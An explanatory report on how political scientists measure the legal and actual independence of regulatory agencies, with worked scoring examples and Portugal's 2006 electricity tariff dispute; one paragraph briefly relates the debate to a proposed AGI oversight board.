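# Measuring the legal and actual independence of regulatory agencies, and what it implies for an AGI board

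## Independent regulators and the gap between law and practice

An independent regulatory agency is a public body that makes and enforces rules for an industry or activity and is not under the direct command of elected politicians. Most rich democracies have such agencies for energy, telecommunications and finance, and many have them for medicines and food safety. The laws that create them usually include some protection from political interference, such as a fixed term for the agency's head or a budget funded by fees instead of the treasury. Political scientists have developed several ways to measure whether that protection works in practice.

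A dispute over Portuguese electricity prices shows why people ask whether regulators are independent in practice. Portugal created its energy regulator, now the Entidade Reguladora dos Serviços Energéticos (ERSE), in 1995, and one of its main tasks is setting tariffs. In October 2006 ERSE estimated that household tariffs would have to rise by 15.7% the next year. *Regulación de las tarifas de electricidad durante el salazarismo* (Bussola 2006) records this figure and the economy minister's reply that the rise would not exceed 6%. On 15 December the socialist government put the 6% limit into a decree, and ERSE's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, resigned in protest the same day. According to Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control*, the government dismissed him at once to keep him from appearing before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it appointed Vítor Santos, an economics professor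 who had been a junior minister in earlier socialist cabinets.

The government did this largely through the law. Before the cap, Portugal Resident's *Energy prices set to soar in 2007* reported that ministers could hold prices down only by changing the law, and that doing so would put the regulator's independence at stake. They changed it by decree-law, which is legislation that the Portuguese cabinet issues itself. Many people believed that the decree violated a European directive on electricity markets, but it still took effect. Tariff rules in Madeira's official gazette, JORAM (2007), add payments to later tariffs to cover the deficits that the cap left.

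### What independence means

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define an agency's political independence as the degree to which it takes day-to-day decisions without interference from politicians, meaning inducements or threats, and without considering what politicians would prefer. The second condition makes the definition strict. A regulator that never hears from the minister but adjusts every proposal to what the minister will accept is not independent in this sense, even though a researcher looking for evidence of pressure would find none.

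De jure (formal) independence is the protection written into the laws that set up and govern an agency. Much of it comes from clauses on who appoints the head and for how long, whether ministers can overturn a decision, and who controls the budget and the staff. Another such clause, removal protection, permits the dismissal of an agency's head or members only for stated causes, such as misconduct. ERSE's current statutes declare it independent and exempt it from government direction. Article 59, as the OECD translates it, requires ERSE to keep the government informed "without prejudice to its operational and decision-making independence".

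De facto (actual) independence is the degree to which an agency takes its daily decisions without interference or deference. ERSE showed a fair amount of it in 2006, when it proposed a figure that ministers clearly did not want, but it could not get that figure adopted. Protection against removal would not have kept its head in office, since the head had already chosen to leave.

Independence is also different from power, and Hanretty and Koop treat the two as separate features of an agency. An agency can be free of political control and still have little to decide, or hold great powers and use them as ministers wish. For example, ERSE's 2002 statutes gave it authority to fine companies that broke certain electricity decrees. In August 2006 the government repealed those decrees, which left ERSE with a power to punish breaches of rules that no longer existed. It did not have a working system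 of penalties until a law of January 2013 created one.

All of this concerns independence from politicians, but the companies that an agency regulates also have reasons to influence it, and the money to try. Lourenço, Ferro and colleagues (2022), in *O Estado Regulador em Portugal*, place regulators between the influence of the government and that of the firms. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, assess de facto independence from each separately, using signs such as how often people move between the agency and the industry. An agency that is more independent of one is not necessarily more independent of the other. Hanretty and Koop discuss the possibility that an agency close to its industry gains an ally against ministers, and so becomes more independent of them by depending on the industry.

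The Portuguese government that overruled the regulator still owned part of Energias de Portugal, the dominant electricity company and the largest firm the regulator oversaw. The company's share price rose by 2.4% in response to the events of 15 December. This report is mainly about independence from politicians, because most of the legal protections are meant to secure it and the main measures are designed to assess it.

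### Why governments delegate

Scholars most often explain why a government would give power to people it cannot command by pointing to credible commitment. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the government has made it hard to break.

Suppose an investor is considering building an electricity network. It will cost €100 million to build and €3 million a year to run, and the government promises tariffs that will bring in €13 million a year. That leaves €10 million a year to repay the investment, which the investor finds acceptable. Once the cables are in the ground, they have no other use. The owner will keep the network running for any income above €3 million a year, because closing it would recover nothing. A government facing an election could then cut tariffs until they brought in only €4 million a year. Voters would be pleased and would still have electricity,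 but the investor would never recover the €100 million. An investor who expects this will not build, even if the minister making the promise is sincere.

*The Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) describes the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out tomorrow, and other people can foresee this. Ennser-Jedenastik adds a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle between promises that are credible because the person making them will still want to keep them, and promises that are credible only because that person will no longer be able to break them. Handing control of tariffs to an independent agency is an attempt to make the second kind of promise. The decree that created Portugal's energy regulator in 1995 explicitly called for marked independence so that companies in the market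 would have confidence in the regulator.

Politicians who delegate a task normally choose someone with similar goals, which political scientists call the ally principle. The argument implies that they should not choose an ally if the purpose is to convince investors that the government will not get its way later, and that they should not keep the power to correct the agency afterwards either. The government therefore has to give up the controls it would keep over an ordinary department, and a later minister, or the same minister in an election year, might want them back.

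Governments also have motives other than credibility for setting up independent agencies. A government that expects to lose office may want to constrain its successors. An agency can also build up specialist knowledge that a ministry, with its wider duties, may lack. And a minister can blame the regulator when customers are angry about a price rise. The Portuguese government could have done this in 2006 but didn't, presumably because it saw more to gain from holding prices down itself.

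Imitation also played a part. Gilardi and Maggetti report that a country was more likely to create an independent regulator when more of them already existed in other countries and sectors. In their view, the need for credibility better explains how much formal independence an agency receives than why it exists. Regulators of utilities such as energy and telecommunications, where investors have the most to fear, do tend to have stronger legal protection than regulators of food safety or the environment.

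### From statute to outcome

The case for independent agencies depends on a chain of steps that Hanretty and Koop describe. Statutory provisions have to make the agency behave independently, that behaviour has to shape policy decisions, and those decisions have to lead to better outcomes, such as more investment or fairer prices. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. A study showing that governments write protective statutes is not evidence of how regulators behave, and a regulator that behaves independently may still decide badly.

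In 2006 Portugal's energy regulator, ERSE, used its own judgment, but the government replaced its decision with a different one. A researcher who looked only at the statute, or only at ERSE's proposal, would have missed the government's intervention.

The last link is probably the hardest to test. Central banks are the best case to study, because inflation is a single number that statisticians publish every month. Even there, Ennser-Jedenastik describes the findings as mixed. Central bank independence is associated with lower inflation in some places and periods, and more clearly in rich countries than in developing ones. Regulators have no equivalent number. Low electricity prices might reflect good regulation or a government that is depriving the network of investment. Ennser-Jedenastik therefore calls it largely unclear whether formal independence directly improves an agency's performance.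 Most of the research in the following sections concerns the first link, from law to behaviour, and does not prove that independence produces good policy.

### When practice departs from the law

Regulators can be less independent in practice than in law. Hanretty and Koop note that in some countries politicians are used to ignoring legal provisions they find onerous. Perhaps more often, politicians comply with the provisions and limit regulators' independence by other means. Late in 2025 the Portuguese government set up a commission on strengthening regulators' independence and, as lisboeta.news reported in *energy regulation*, put Vasconcelos, the former head of ERSE, in charge. The commission published its findings in June 2026. According to the news agency Lusa, in *Portugal* (2026), it concluded that governments rarely need to abolish a regulator because they can "repoliticise" it by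 choosing its leaders, controlling its budget or narrowing its remit.

The commission considered the independence of regulators' decision-making secure, but saw a danger in unstable budgets and too many requirements for ministerial permission. As Alves (2026) reports in *Comissão recomenda fusão entre reguladores nas áreas financeira (CMVM, BdP e ASF)*, it judged regulators outside finance far more exposed to "informal capture" by politicians, because financial regulators are backed by the European Central Bank and the euro area's system of central banks. This difference in exposure comes from outside Portugal's own statutes.

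An agency can also be more independent in practice than in law. In Commonwealth countries, statutes commonly give ministers broad powers over an agency that are meant for emergencies. Anyone reading such a statute would conclude that the minister runs the agency, but the minister may hardly ever use those powers. Gilardi and Maggetti name Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority as agencies that appear more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications agency as cases of the reverse.

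Hanretty and Koop suggest several reasons why a minister might leave a legal power unused. The minister may believe that independent regulation works, or may value having someone else to blame. The minister may also think interference is improper, or expect it to draw criticism where independence is the norm. None of these reasons depends on the text of the statute, so all of them can weaken while the text stays the same.

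Two features of a country's politics may also matter. One is the rule of law, meaning how far governments and citizens obey the law and courts can enforce it. Researchers usually measure it with a World Bank index. Politicians who are used to accepting judges' rulings may also accept the decisions of regulators, who often act rather like judges.

The other is the number of veto players, meaning the parties, chambers or offices that must consent before policy or law can change. If punishing a regulator requires a new law, and three coalition partners must agree to that law, the regulator has less to fear from any one of them. A single party that controls both cabinet and parliament can act much faster.

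Scholars disagree about how veto players, the parties who must agree to any change in the rules, affect the decision to delegate. Some see them as a substitute for an independent agency, because investors can already trust rules to last when many parties must agree to change them. Others see them as a precondition, because a promise of independence is worth little if the government can easily revoke it. Gilardi compared Western European countries and found support for both views. Central banks had more formal independence in countries with many veto players, as the second view predicts, while regulatory agencies had more in countries with few, as the first predicts. Gilardi presents this as a puzzle for existing theories. It also means that the regulators with the strongest legal protection may often be in the countries where a government could most easily repeal it.

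### The democratic objection

Some scholars doubt that agencies should be so well protected. Voters choose parties partly for their policies, and a party that cannot direct the state cannot carry those policies out. The political scientist Peter Mair argued in 2008 that the spread of independent agencies was among the main challenges to government by elected parties. Giandomenico Majone and Fritz Scharpf had earlier defended delegation, arguing that a government also earns legitimacy by producing good policy and that independent bodies can help it do so. Critics of delegation can see the 2006 price cap as an elected government shielding households from a steep rise in their bills, while defenders can see it as a broken promise to investors that left later customers to pay.

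People have the same argument about proposals for an AGI board, a statutory body that would oversee the most capable AI systems or a state-run project to build them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Supporters of an independent board worry that elected leaders would trade safety for short-term advantage, or use such systems to entrench themselves in power. Critics reply that decisions this important should rest with people voters can remove.

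## Scoring independence from the text of the law

To compare the formal independence of regulators, researchers list the clauses in each agency's law that should protect it from politicians, award points for the strength of each clause, and combine the points into a score. Two researchers who read every clause the same way can still reach different scores, because they have to decide how many points to award each clause and how much weight to give it.

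### From central banks to regulators

The method comes from research on central banks. Most early studies ranked the laws of rich countries only. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) coded the laws of up to 72 countries, 51 of them developing, for each of four periods between 1950 and 1989. Their index has 16 items, each scored from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal make up 20% of the total. Authority over monetary policy and the wording of the bank's objectives count for 15% each. The other 50% depends on limits on lending to the government, since a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can cover its deficits with new money.

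On the objectives item, a bank scores highest if its law makes price stability the main goal and gives the bank final authority in a conflict with the government. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that this item measures how single-mindedly the bank must fight inflation rather than its general independence from government. They included it because they wanted to explain inflation.

Cukierman and colleagues also saw two problems with relying on the law alone. No law can settle in advance who has authority in every situation, so tradition or power politics fills the gaps. Even where the law is explicit, people may not follow it. The article opens with a children's story in which Frog puts a box of cookies on a high shelf to stop himself and Toad from eating them, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder. To better capture actual independence, the researchers also counted how often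 governors left office and sent a questionnaire to specialists.

Central banks have since gained legal protection in most of the world. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* describes five decades of reform that generally made these banks more independent of the executive.

Regulators do not lend to governments, so half of the central bank index does not apply to their laws. In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) applied most of the items on the governor separately to the agency's head and its board, and replaced the monetary items with others on the agency's relations with politicians, its finances and its powers. He scored 33 regulators in seven countries. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) extended the scoring to 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries and seven sectors. Most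 later work on regulators uses or criticizes this index.

### Gilardi's 21 items

The index has five groups of items. Six items describe the agency's head: the length of the term, who appoints the head, the grounds for dismissal, whether the head may hold another government post, whether the term is renewable, and whether the law requires the head to be independent. The same six items apply to the members of the board. Four items describe relations with government and parliament, and four more describe finances and internal organisation. The last group has one item, whether the agency alone regulates the sector (exclusive competence).

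Each answer has a fixed value. A term of more than eight years for the agency's head scores 1.00, six to eight years scores 0.80, five years 0.60 and four years 0.40. A shorter term, or one whose length the appointer chooses, scores 0.20, and no fixed term scores 0. A head chosen by the agency's own board gets the top score for appointment. Appointment by a mix of parliament and government scores 0.75, by parliament alone 0.50, by the whole cabinet 0.25, and by one or two ministers 0.

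The dismissal item measures protection from removal. A law that rules out dismissal scores 1.00, and one that allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67. A law that doesn't mention dismissal scores 0.33, and one that leaves it to the appointer's discretion scores 0. Cukierman and colleagues had instead given the full 1.00 to a central bank whose law had no provision for dismissal.

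Gilardi's index is about statutes, but he sent questionnaires to officials at the agencies instead of reading most of the statutes himself, because the documents were hard to find and in many languages. The questions were factual, but the accuracy of the scores depends on how well the officials knew the laws governing their agencies.

### Scoring a statute

An invented energy regulator shows how the arithmetic works. *Comparing regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2009) surveyed 175 agencies in 88 countries and described a "modal regulator" that combines the most common answers. Most of the example's provisions come from that regulator, and the other two are invented. Its funding comes partly from the government and partly from industry fees, and the minister appoints the board on the same terms as the agency's head.

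| Item | Provision in the invented law | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Head's term | Five years | 0.60 |
| Appointment of head | By one minister | 0.00 |
| Dismissal of head | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| Other government posts | Forbidden | 1.00 |
| Reappointment | Allowed more than once | 0.00 |
| Independence required of head | Yes | 1.00 |
| Average for the head | | 0.545 |
| Average for the board | Same six provisions | 0.545 |
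| Formal statement of independence | Yes | 1.00 |
| Duties to government | Annual report, for information only | 0.67 |
| Duties to parliament | Annual report, for information only | 0.67 |
| Power to overturn decisions | Courts only | 1.00 |
| Average for political relations | | 0.835 |
| Source of budget | Government and industry fees | 0.50 |
| Control of budget | Government | 0.00 |
| Internal organisation | Agency decides | 1.00 |
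| Staffing | Agency decides | 1.00 |
| Average for finance and organisation | | 0.625 |
| Competence | Agency alone | 1.00 |
| Total: average of the five groups | | 0.71 |

A score of 0.71 is high. In Gilardi's first dataset, Italy's telecommunications regulator scored the same and Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, scored 0.64. The highest score among the 106 regulators in the later dataset was 0.83. Yet in this invented case a minister picks the head and every member of the board, can reappoint them as often as he likes, and controls the budget. Politicians can also give the modal regulator policy instructions, but this doesn't lower its score because Gilardi's index has no item on instructions.

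Each of the five groups counts for 1/5 of the total, however many items it contains. The head's term is one of six items in its group, so it counts for 1/30. Competence is the only item in its group, so it counts for 1/5, six times as much.

Suppose the government amends the invented law so that the head and board have no fixed term and the minister can dismiss any of them at will. Four items fall to zero, but the total drops only from 0.71 to 0.63. If the government instead keeps those protections but makes the agency share its regulatory powers with the ministry, one item falls from 1.00 to 0.25, and the total drops from 0.71 to 0.56. The index therefore rates an agency as more independent when the minister can dismiss its leaders at will than when they are protected but the agency shares its powers.

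Gilardi gave the groups equal weight. He wrote that one could reasonably argue that the status of the agency head matters more than other things, but that any way of combining the groups would be "unavoidably arbitrary". He reached similar conclusions when he repeated his analysis with different weights, which gives some support to his statistical results, but less to using the scores to judge how well a particular statute protects a particular agency.

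### Which regulators have the most formal independence

The average score across the 106 cases was 0.41, including 23 cases that scored zero because a ministry regulated the sector directly. Without those 23, the average was about 0.52.

The sector made a large difference. After allowing for differences in national politics, Gilardi found that regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about 0.32 higher than regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. Financial and competition regulators scored about 0.22 higher than that group. The credible commitment argument predicts this pattern, but Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator only 0.44, and Gilardi accepts that credibility can't explain these two scores.

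Britain, Ireland, France and Sweden gave their regulators much more formal independence than Germany and Switzerland did. Germany scored low partly because the index counts regulation by a ministry as zero. Its telecommunications and financial regulators scored about 0.5 in the earlier dataset, but a ministry still regulated the economics of electricity.

Gilardi also tested whether governments use independent agencies to constrain their successors. He measured replacement risk, which is high when governments are short-lived and the parties in office differ widely from one government to the next. A government that expects to lose office gains by putting policy outside its successor's control. But if it also expects to return soon, it will spend much of the agency's life bound by its own law. Independence should therefore rise with replacement risk up to a point and then fall.

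His results fitted this. In his simplest model, formal independence peaked at a replacement risk of about 0.39 (the range in his sample was 0.03 to 0.57) and declined slightly at higher risks. A weakness in the data is that he used each country's average risk between 1960 and 2000, not the risk when the government created the agency.

### What is wrong with adding up points

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, made five criticisms of indices like these. The most basic is that they mix up independence and power. An agency scores higher on Gilardi's competence item if it is the only regulator in its sector. Some indices for particular industries go further, such as one for telecommunications that gives a regulator more points for greater powers to settle disputes between networks. If agencies with high scores produce better results, nobody can tell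 whether independence or the extra powers made the difference.

The competence item has some merit, because an agency that must decide jointly with a ministry can't decide without the ministry's influence. But it is hard to see why the item should count six times as much as the head's term.

Hanretty and Koop also objected that researchers had built assumptions about what a law's silence means into their indices without checking whether they fit the evidence. Gilardi's index, for example, gives zero both to a law that lets an agency's head hold another government post and to a law that doesn't mention the matter. In a country where everyone takes for granted that a minister would never run a regulator, the drafters may not have thought of forbidding it. But silence may also leave ministers free to do as they please.

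Scoring also requires ranking the possible answers to each item. Some items, such as term length, have a natural order, but for others the ranking rests on a guess about which politicians are the greater threat to an agency's independence. Gilardi gives more points for appointment by parliament than for appointment by the cabinet, but a cabinet with a majority in parliament may control both. If each party in parliament can fill some of the seats, the board may be more partisan than one chosen by a minister.

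The remaining two criticisms are that researchers chose the weights by judgment, or made them equal because they had no better idea, and that they spaced the scores for each item's answers evenly. Gilardi's item on renewal gives 1.00 when reappointment is impossible, 0.50 when the head can serve one more term, and 0 when there is no limit. But the first reappointment probably matters much more than later ones, because a head who wants a second term has a reason to please the minister, whereas one who has already served two may be ready to retire.

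### Letting the data set the weights

Hanretty and Koop instead used a latent trait model, a statistical model that infers an unobserved quantity from the pattern of answers to many questions. Examiners use such models to mark tests. They can't observe a student's ability, but strong students tend to get the same questions right, so the pattern of answers shows which questions are hard and which have little to do with ability. In Hanretty and Koop's model, the agencies are the students, Gilardi's items are the questions, and formal independence is the ability being inferred.

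The data came from their 2009 survey of 502 regulators in Gilardi's seven sectors, of which 175 replied. They presented the survey as one about governance because officials might otherwise have been tempted to make their agency sound independent. They also checked the answers of 20 European competition authorities against the statutes and found good agreement (0.79, where 1 is perfect). Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not hold for poorer ones.

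The version they used is called the graded response model. For agency *i* and item *j*, it assumes an underlying score

yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where θᵢ is the agency's formal independence, βⱼ is the item's discrimination parameter, αⱼ is a constant for the item and εᵢⱼ is random error. Nobody observes *y*. It determines the answer by where it falls among a series of thresholds. If *y* is below the lowest threshold for the item on term length, the law is in the weakest category, perhaps with no fixed term. If it passes one threshold, the law is in the next category up, and so on to the longest terms. The model estimates each threshold separately, so the steps between answers don't have to be equal.

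A provision's threshold is the level of formal independence at which an agency is as likely as not to have that provision in its law. In the first model, the threshold was about 1 on the scale for a formal statement of independence and about 2 for at least a shared say over the agency's internal organisation. Politicians who give an agency little formal independence tend to grant the statement but keep control of the organisation.

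The discrimination parameter shows how closely an item tracks independence, and it acts as the item's weight. In an invented example, half of agencies at 0.5 on the scale have a certain clause in their laws, and the random errors follow a standard normal distribution. If the clause has a discrimination of 2, an agency at 0 has a 16% chance of having it and an agency at 1 has an 84% chance, so finding the clause in a law is strong evidence of independence. If the discrimination is only 0.2, the chances are 46% and 54%, and finding the clause is almost no evidence. A negative value means that supposedly protective answers are more common in laws that are otherwise weak.

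### The items that failed

Four of Gilardi's items had discrimination parameters near or below zero: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, the agency's obligations to parliament, and exclusive competence. Hanretty and Koop removed them and re-estimated the model.

Every index the researchers knew of included how an agency's head is appointed. Surprisingly, laws that take this choice away from ministers did not tend to protect agencies in other ways. The researchers recommended dropping the item from measures of formal independence, but they left open the possibility that the method of appointment affects how independently an agency behaves.

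The result on parliament is easier to understand. Gilardi gives more points to an agency with fewer duties to report to parliament, but agencies with heavier duties tended to have stronger protection elsewhere in their laws. A legislature that frees an agency from ministers may well want to monitor it.

The surviving items on the head and board had more weight than in Gilardi's index, and those on running the organisation, including its funding and budget, had less. Hanretty and Koop recommend that a researcher with time to look up only one fact about an agency choose the length of its board members' terms, because that item distinguishes well between agencies at many levels of independence. Moving budget control from the government to an audit office was an easy concession for politicians. The hardest concessions were terms of more than six years and full control of internal organisation.

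The meaning of a law's silence depended on which provision was missing. Agencies whose laws set no term for the head or board tended to have little formal independence. But an agency whose law had no clause on dismissal could be better protected than one whose law had an explicit but weak clause. Hanretty and Koop therefore suggest treating silence as missing information.

This approach is limited because the model measures which provisions tend to appear together, not which ones stop a minister from interfering. If drafters everywhere copied the same effective safeguard into both strong and weak laws, it would have a low discrimination parameter and the model would give it almost no weight. Budget clauses get a low weight because they are a poor guide to the rest of the statute, but a government could still control an agency by cutting its funds. Hanretty and Koop recognise that theory might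 justify keeping an item regardless of the data, but they didn't think anyone knew enough about independence to make that judgement.

### When the choice of measure matters

For some purposes, the choice of method matters little. Hanretty and Koop compared both sets of scores with another scholar's ratings of how independent 16 European agencies were in practice. The new scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings, only slightly better than the 0.23 for the old scores, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. With so few agencies, neither correlation was statistically significant.

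The choice of scoring method does affect the finding on replacement risk. Hanretty and Koop took Gilardi's data on the 106 regulators, rescored them with their model and repeated his analysis. The sectors still differed in much the same way, and countries with more veto players still gave regulators less formal independence. But independence no longer rose and then fell as a government's risk of being replaced increased. It only rose, and more gently than before, so there was no longer any sign that governments hold back when they expect to return to office quickly.

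The theory behind the curve may still be right, since the evidence for it was never strong. But the curve depends on how one scores the dependent variable, so it is not a safe basis for predicting when politicians will protect an agency. The difference between sectors is a much safer basis because it appears on both measures.

### American agencies and wider datasets

Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon observe that researchers have measured agency autonomy in distinct and often incomparable ways. In the United States, the usual shortcut was to classify an agency as an independent commission if it had several members with fixed terms and protection from removal, and as part of the ordinary executive otherwise.

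Selin (2015), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, replaced the two categories with scores based on 50 legal features of 321 federal agencies and bureaus. Selin used the law as it stood at the time, since Congress keeps amending it. For example, Congress changed the Department of Energy's statute more than 40 times between 1977 and 2013 (Selin 2013, an earlier version of the paper). Like Hanretty and Koop, Selin used a latent variable model, but with two scales. One covers limits on whom politicians can appoint and remove, and the other covers limits on their power to review the agency's decisions. Examples of the second kind are exemptions from White House checks on new rules and from Congress's yearly vote on the agency's budget. The average agency scores zero on both scales.

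The two can come apart, as a few scores from the 2013 version show:

| Agency | Independence of decision makers | Independence of policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1.05 | 3.42 |
| NASA (space agency) | 1.82 | −0.12 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | −0.79 | 2.08 |

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration has a five-year term but no legal protection from removal, while many of the agency's decisions are not subject to outside review. NASA has legal limits on who can fill its senior posts, but the White House and the defence secretary can review its decisions. A single score would place both agencies somewhere in the middle, without showing whether their independence comes from rules about their leaders or from limits on outside review.

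Selin then compared the scores with a survey in which federal executives rated how much influence politicians had over policy in their own agency. Executives in agencies with more protection from review reported less influence from the White House and from both parties in Congress. Limits on appointment and removal made no detectable difference to the ratings. Removal protection may do less than lawyers suppose, but Selin points out another explanation. A president who has already put loyal people in charge doesn't need to interfere, so staff may see no interference. Such an agency is not independent under the strict definition, which also excludes deference to politicians' wishes.

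As in Hanretty and Koop's data, some forms of oversight were more common among more independent agencies. Agencies with an inspector general, who reports to Congress on their work, tended to score higher on protection from review. Selin suggests that Congress uses inspectors general to get information about agencies it can't otherwise control easily. Subtracting points for every duty to report would therefore lower the scores of some of the best-protected agencies.

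Jacint Jordana, Xavier Fernández-i-Marín and Andrea Bianculli built the widest dataset, coding 799 regulatory agencies in 115 countries. They score political independence separately from managerial autonomy, public accountability and regulatory powers. This avoids confusing independence with power, a mistake Hanretty and Koop had criticised, and lets researchers test whether agencies with more powers have more or less protection.

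### Scores that change over time

Most of these datasets measure independence at a single point in time. Susana Coroado tracked the formal independence of 11 Portuguese regulators over time and found that it varied considerably across agencies and periods. A single score for Portugal, or even for its energy regulator, can therefore be out of date within a few years.

In 2013 Portugal adopted a framework law with common rules for its regulators. Lourenço, Coroado and colleagues concluded that the law strengthened the impartiality of regulators' decisions but kept restrictions on their independence, and that the possibility of political interference still weakened that independence in practice. An index that averages all the clauses can show such a law as a modest overall gain.

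Gilardi's index has an item on who can overturn an agency's decisions, but none on how easily the government can change the law under which the agency makes them. The score of ERSE, the Portuguese energy regulator, would therefore not reflect some of what happened in 2006, when the cabinet capped electricity prices with a decree-law of its own. The same statute would have protected the regulator more in a country where such a change needs the consent of several parties, but the score would have been the same.

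## Reading independence from the departures of agency heads

A researcher would have to follow an agency's dealings with ministers to observe directly whether it behaves independently. Hanretty and Koop thought this too complex to do consistently for enough agencies to support a statistical analysis. The dates when each agency head took office and left are easier to find. If ministers get rid of heads who displease them, those dates should show it.

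Two measures of independence use the dates when agency heads leave office. The turnover rate (TOR) is one divided by the average tenure, in years, of an agency's heads. Political vulnerability (VUL) is the share of government changes that are followed within six months by a change of agency head. High values of either suggest that an agency is less independent. Researchers first developed both measures for central banks and later applied them to regulators.

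### Turnover at central banks

Argentine law gave the governor of the central bank a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989 they served for about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues described this case in 1992 and calculated turnover rates for the central banks in their study. Argentina had the highest rate, at 0.93 changes a year, and Iceland the lowest, with one change in 29 years. Spain's rate of 0.20 tied for the highest among industrial countries, and more than half of the developing countries exceeded it.

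They treated rapid turnover as a sign of low independence for several reasons. A government that often chooses a new governor has more chances to pick a compliant one, and may be firing those who resist. A governor who expects to leave before the next election also has little reason to start a policy whose benefits will come only after it. In most countries elections are about four years apart or more, so the researchers thought that independence probably starts to suffer seriously between 0.20 and 0.25 changes a year, when governors no longer outlast governments. They doubted that differences in turnover below 0.20 indicated much about independence.

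The length of a central bank governor's legal term had little to do with how long the governor stayed. Term length and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover. Among developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often, but it had no clear relationship with the index of legal independence.

Cukierman and colleagues also expected a governor's departure to be a worse sign if it came during or shortly after a change of government, but they left this for later work. Cukierman and Webb (1995) took up the question in *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, and VUL comes from that research.

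### Calculating the two measures

A hypothetical agency opened in January 2000 and had four heads over the next 16 years. The country's government changed five times in that period, in October 2001, October 2004, April 2007, March 2011 and September 2015.

| Head | In office | Tenure | Time from latest government change to departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2000 to January 2005 | 5 years | 3 months |
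| Second | January 2005 to January 2008 | 3 years | 9 months |
| Third | January 2008 to January 2014 | 6 years | 34 months |
| Fourth | January 2014 to January 2016 | 2 years | 4 months |

The average tenure is 16/4, or four years, so TOR is 1/4, or 0.25. Two of the five government changes led to a new agency head within six months, so VUL is 2/5, or 0.40. The second head's departure doesn't count because it came nine months after a change of government. If the window were a year long, VUL would be 0.60.

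Hanretty and Koop count a government as new after any election, change of prime minister or change in the parties in the cabinet. A government that wins re-election therefore counts as new, although it has less reason to replace an agency head it chose itself.

The study's main example of a politically vulnerable agency is the Hellenic Capital Market Commission, which regulates Greek financial markets. Greece had five changes of government during the study period, and only one brought a new head. The agency's VUL is therefore 1/5, or 0.20, more than twice the average of 0.09 for all the regulators studied. Its TOR was also above the average of 0.19, which means that its heads typically served less than about five and a quarter years.

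The only change of head came after the conservatives won the election of March 2004, when the new government replaced the commission's entire board and appointed Alexis Pilavios to lead it. The previous head, who had served under the socialists and was married to one of their ministers, soon faced prosecution for negligence.

A VUL of 0.20 would be weak evidence without this history. If heads leave at the average rate of 0.19 a year for reasons unconnected with politics, about 9% of government changes will still be followed by a departure within six months. Over five government changes, the chance of at least one such coincidence is more than one in three. VUL also doesn't count how many other people left, so the removal of a whole board is scored the same as one retirement.

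### Scores for 87 regulators

Hanretty and Koop collected the dates for 321 heads of 87 agencies in Western Europe, usually from the agency's founding onwards. They used press releases from agencies and governments, and searched newspaper archives. When they could find only the year of an appointment, they assumed January.

They then combined the two measures into one score. TOR and VUL have different averages and spreads, so they first put both on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely the values vary. They averaged the two results and subtracted that from one, so that higher scores mean more independence. With the rounded figures they report, the formula is

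score = 1 − ½ × [(TOR − 0.19)/0.12 + (VUL − 0.09)/0.14]

The invented agency is 0.5 standard deviations above the average on TOR and about 2.2 above it on VUL. Its score is 1 minus the mean of these two figures (about 1.36), or −0.36. An average agency scores 1, and real agencies' scores ranged from −2.03 to 1.88. Sweden's environmental regulator, with a TOR of 0.07 and a VUL of zero, scores about 1.8.

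Combining the measures can cancel out some of the errors in each, but only if they measure the same thing. The correlation between them was just 0.33. Hanretty and Koop attribute this mostly to agencies whose VUL was zero, in some cases because there had been few changes of government since the agency was created. If there have been two changes, for example, an agency's VUL can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Among agencies with a VUL above zero, the correlation was 0.56.

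Even a moderate correlation is not strong evidence that both measures reflect political pressure, because an agency that changes its head often will have more departures just after elections by chance alone. Random departures at the average turnover rate would produce a VUL of about 0.09, which is the average that Hanretty and Koop found. This rough calculation suggests that across Western Europe as a whole, heads were no more likely to leave after a change of government than at other times. Some agencies may still have been much more exposed than others, and the scores are meant to measure those differences.

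The average TOR of 0.19 is just below the range in which Cukierman and colleagues expected turnover to start harming independence. If their reasoning about governors also holds for regulators, TOR is more useful for identifying agencies with very rapid turnover than for ranking the rest.

### The ways a head can leave

Hanretty set out the reasoning behind VUL in earlier work on public broadcasters. Suppose a head leaves four months after a new government takes office. If her term had run out, the law may have timed terms to follow elections, which makes the post partly political. If the timing was an accident, it may still make the post look political. If she left early, the government may have forced her out, or she may have felt that new ministers should be free to choose the head. Hanretty treats all of these as signs of dependence, but the accidental case is a much weaker sign, since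 nobody has interfered.

Outright dismissals were rare among European regulators because most agency heads in trouble resigned first. Svein Aasmundstad, who ran Norway's financial regulator, left in May 1992 after a dispute with the agency's board and the finance ministry. His successor took the post only after parliament had reaffirmed the agency's independence. Steen Gade left Denmark's environment agency because he believed the centre-right government wanted to severely underfund environmental work.

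Gade resigned two years after that government took office, so his departure affects TOR but not VUL. The same is true of Jorge Vasconcelos's resignation from the Portuguese energy regulator in 2006, because the government that overruled him had been in office since March 2005.

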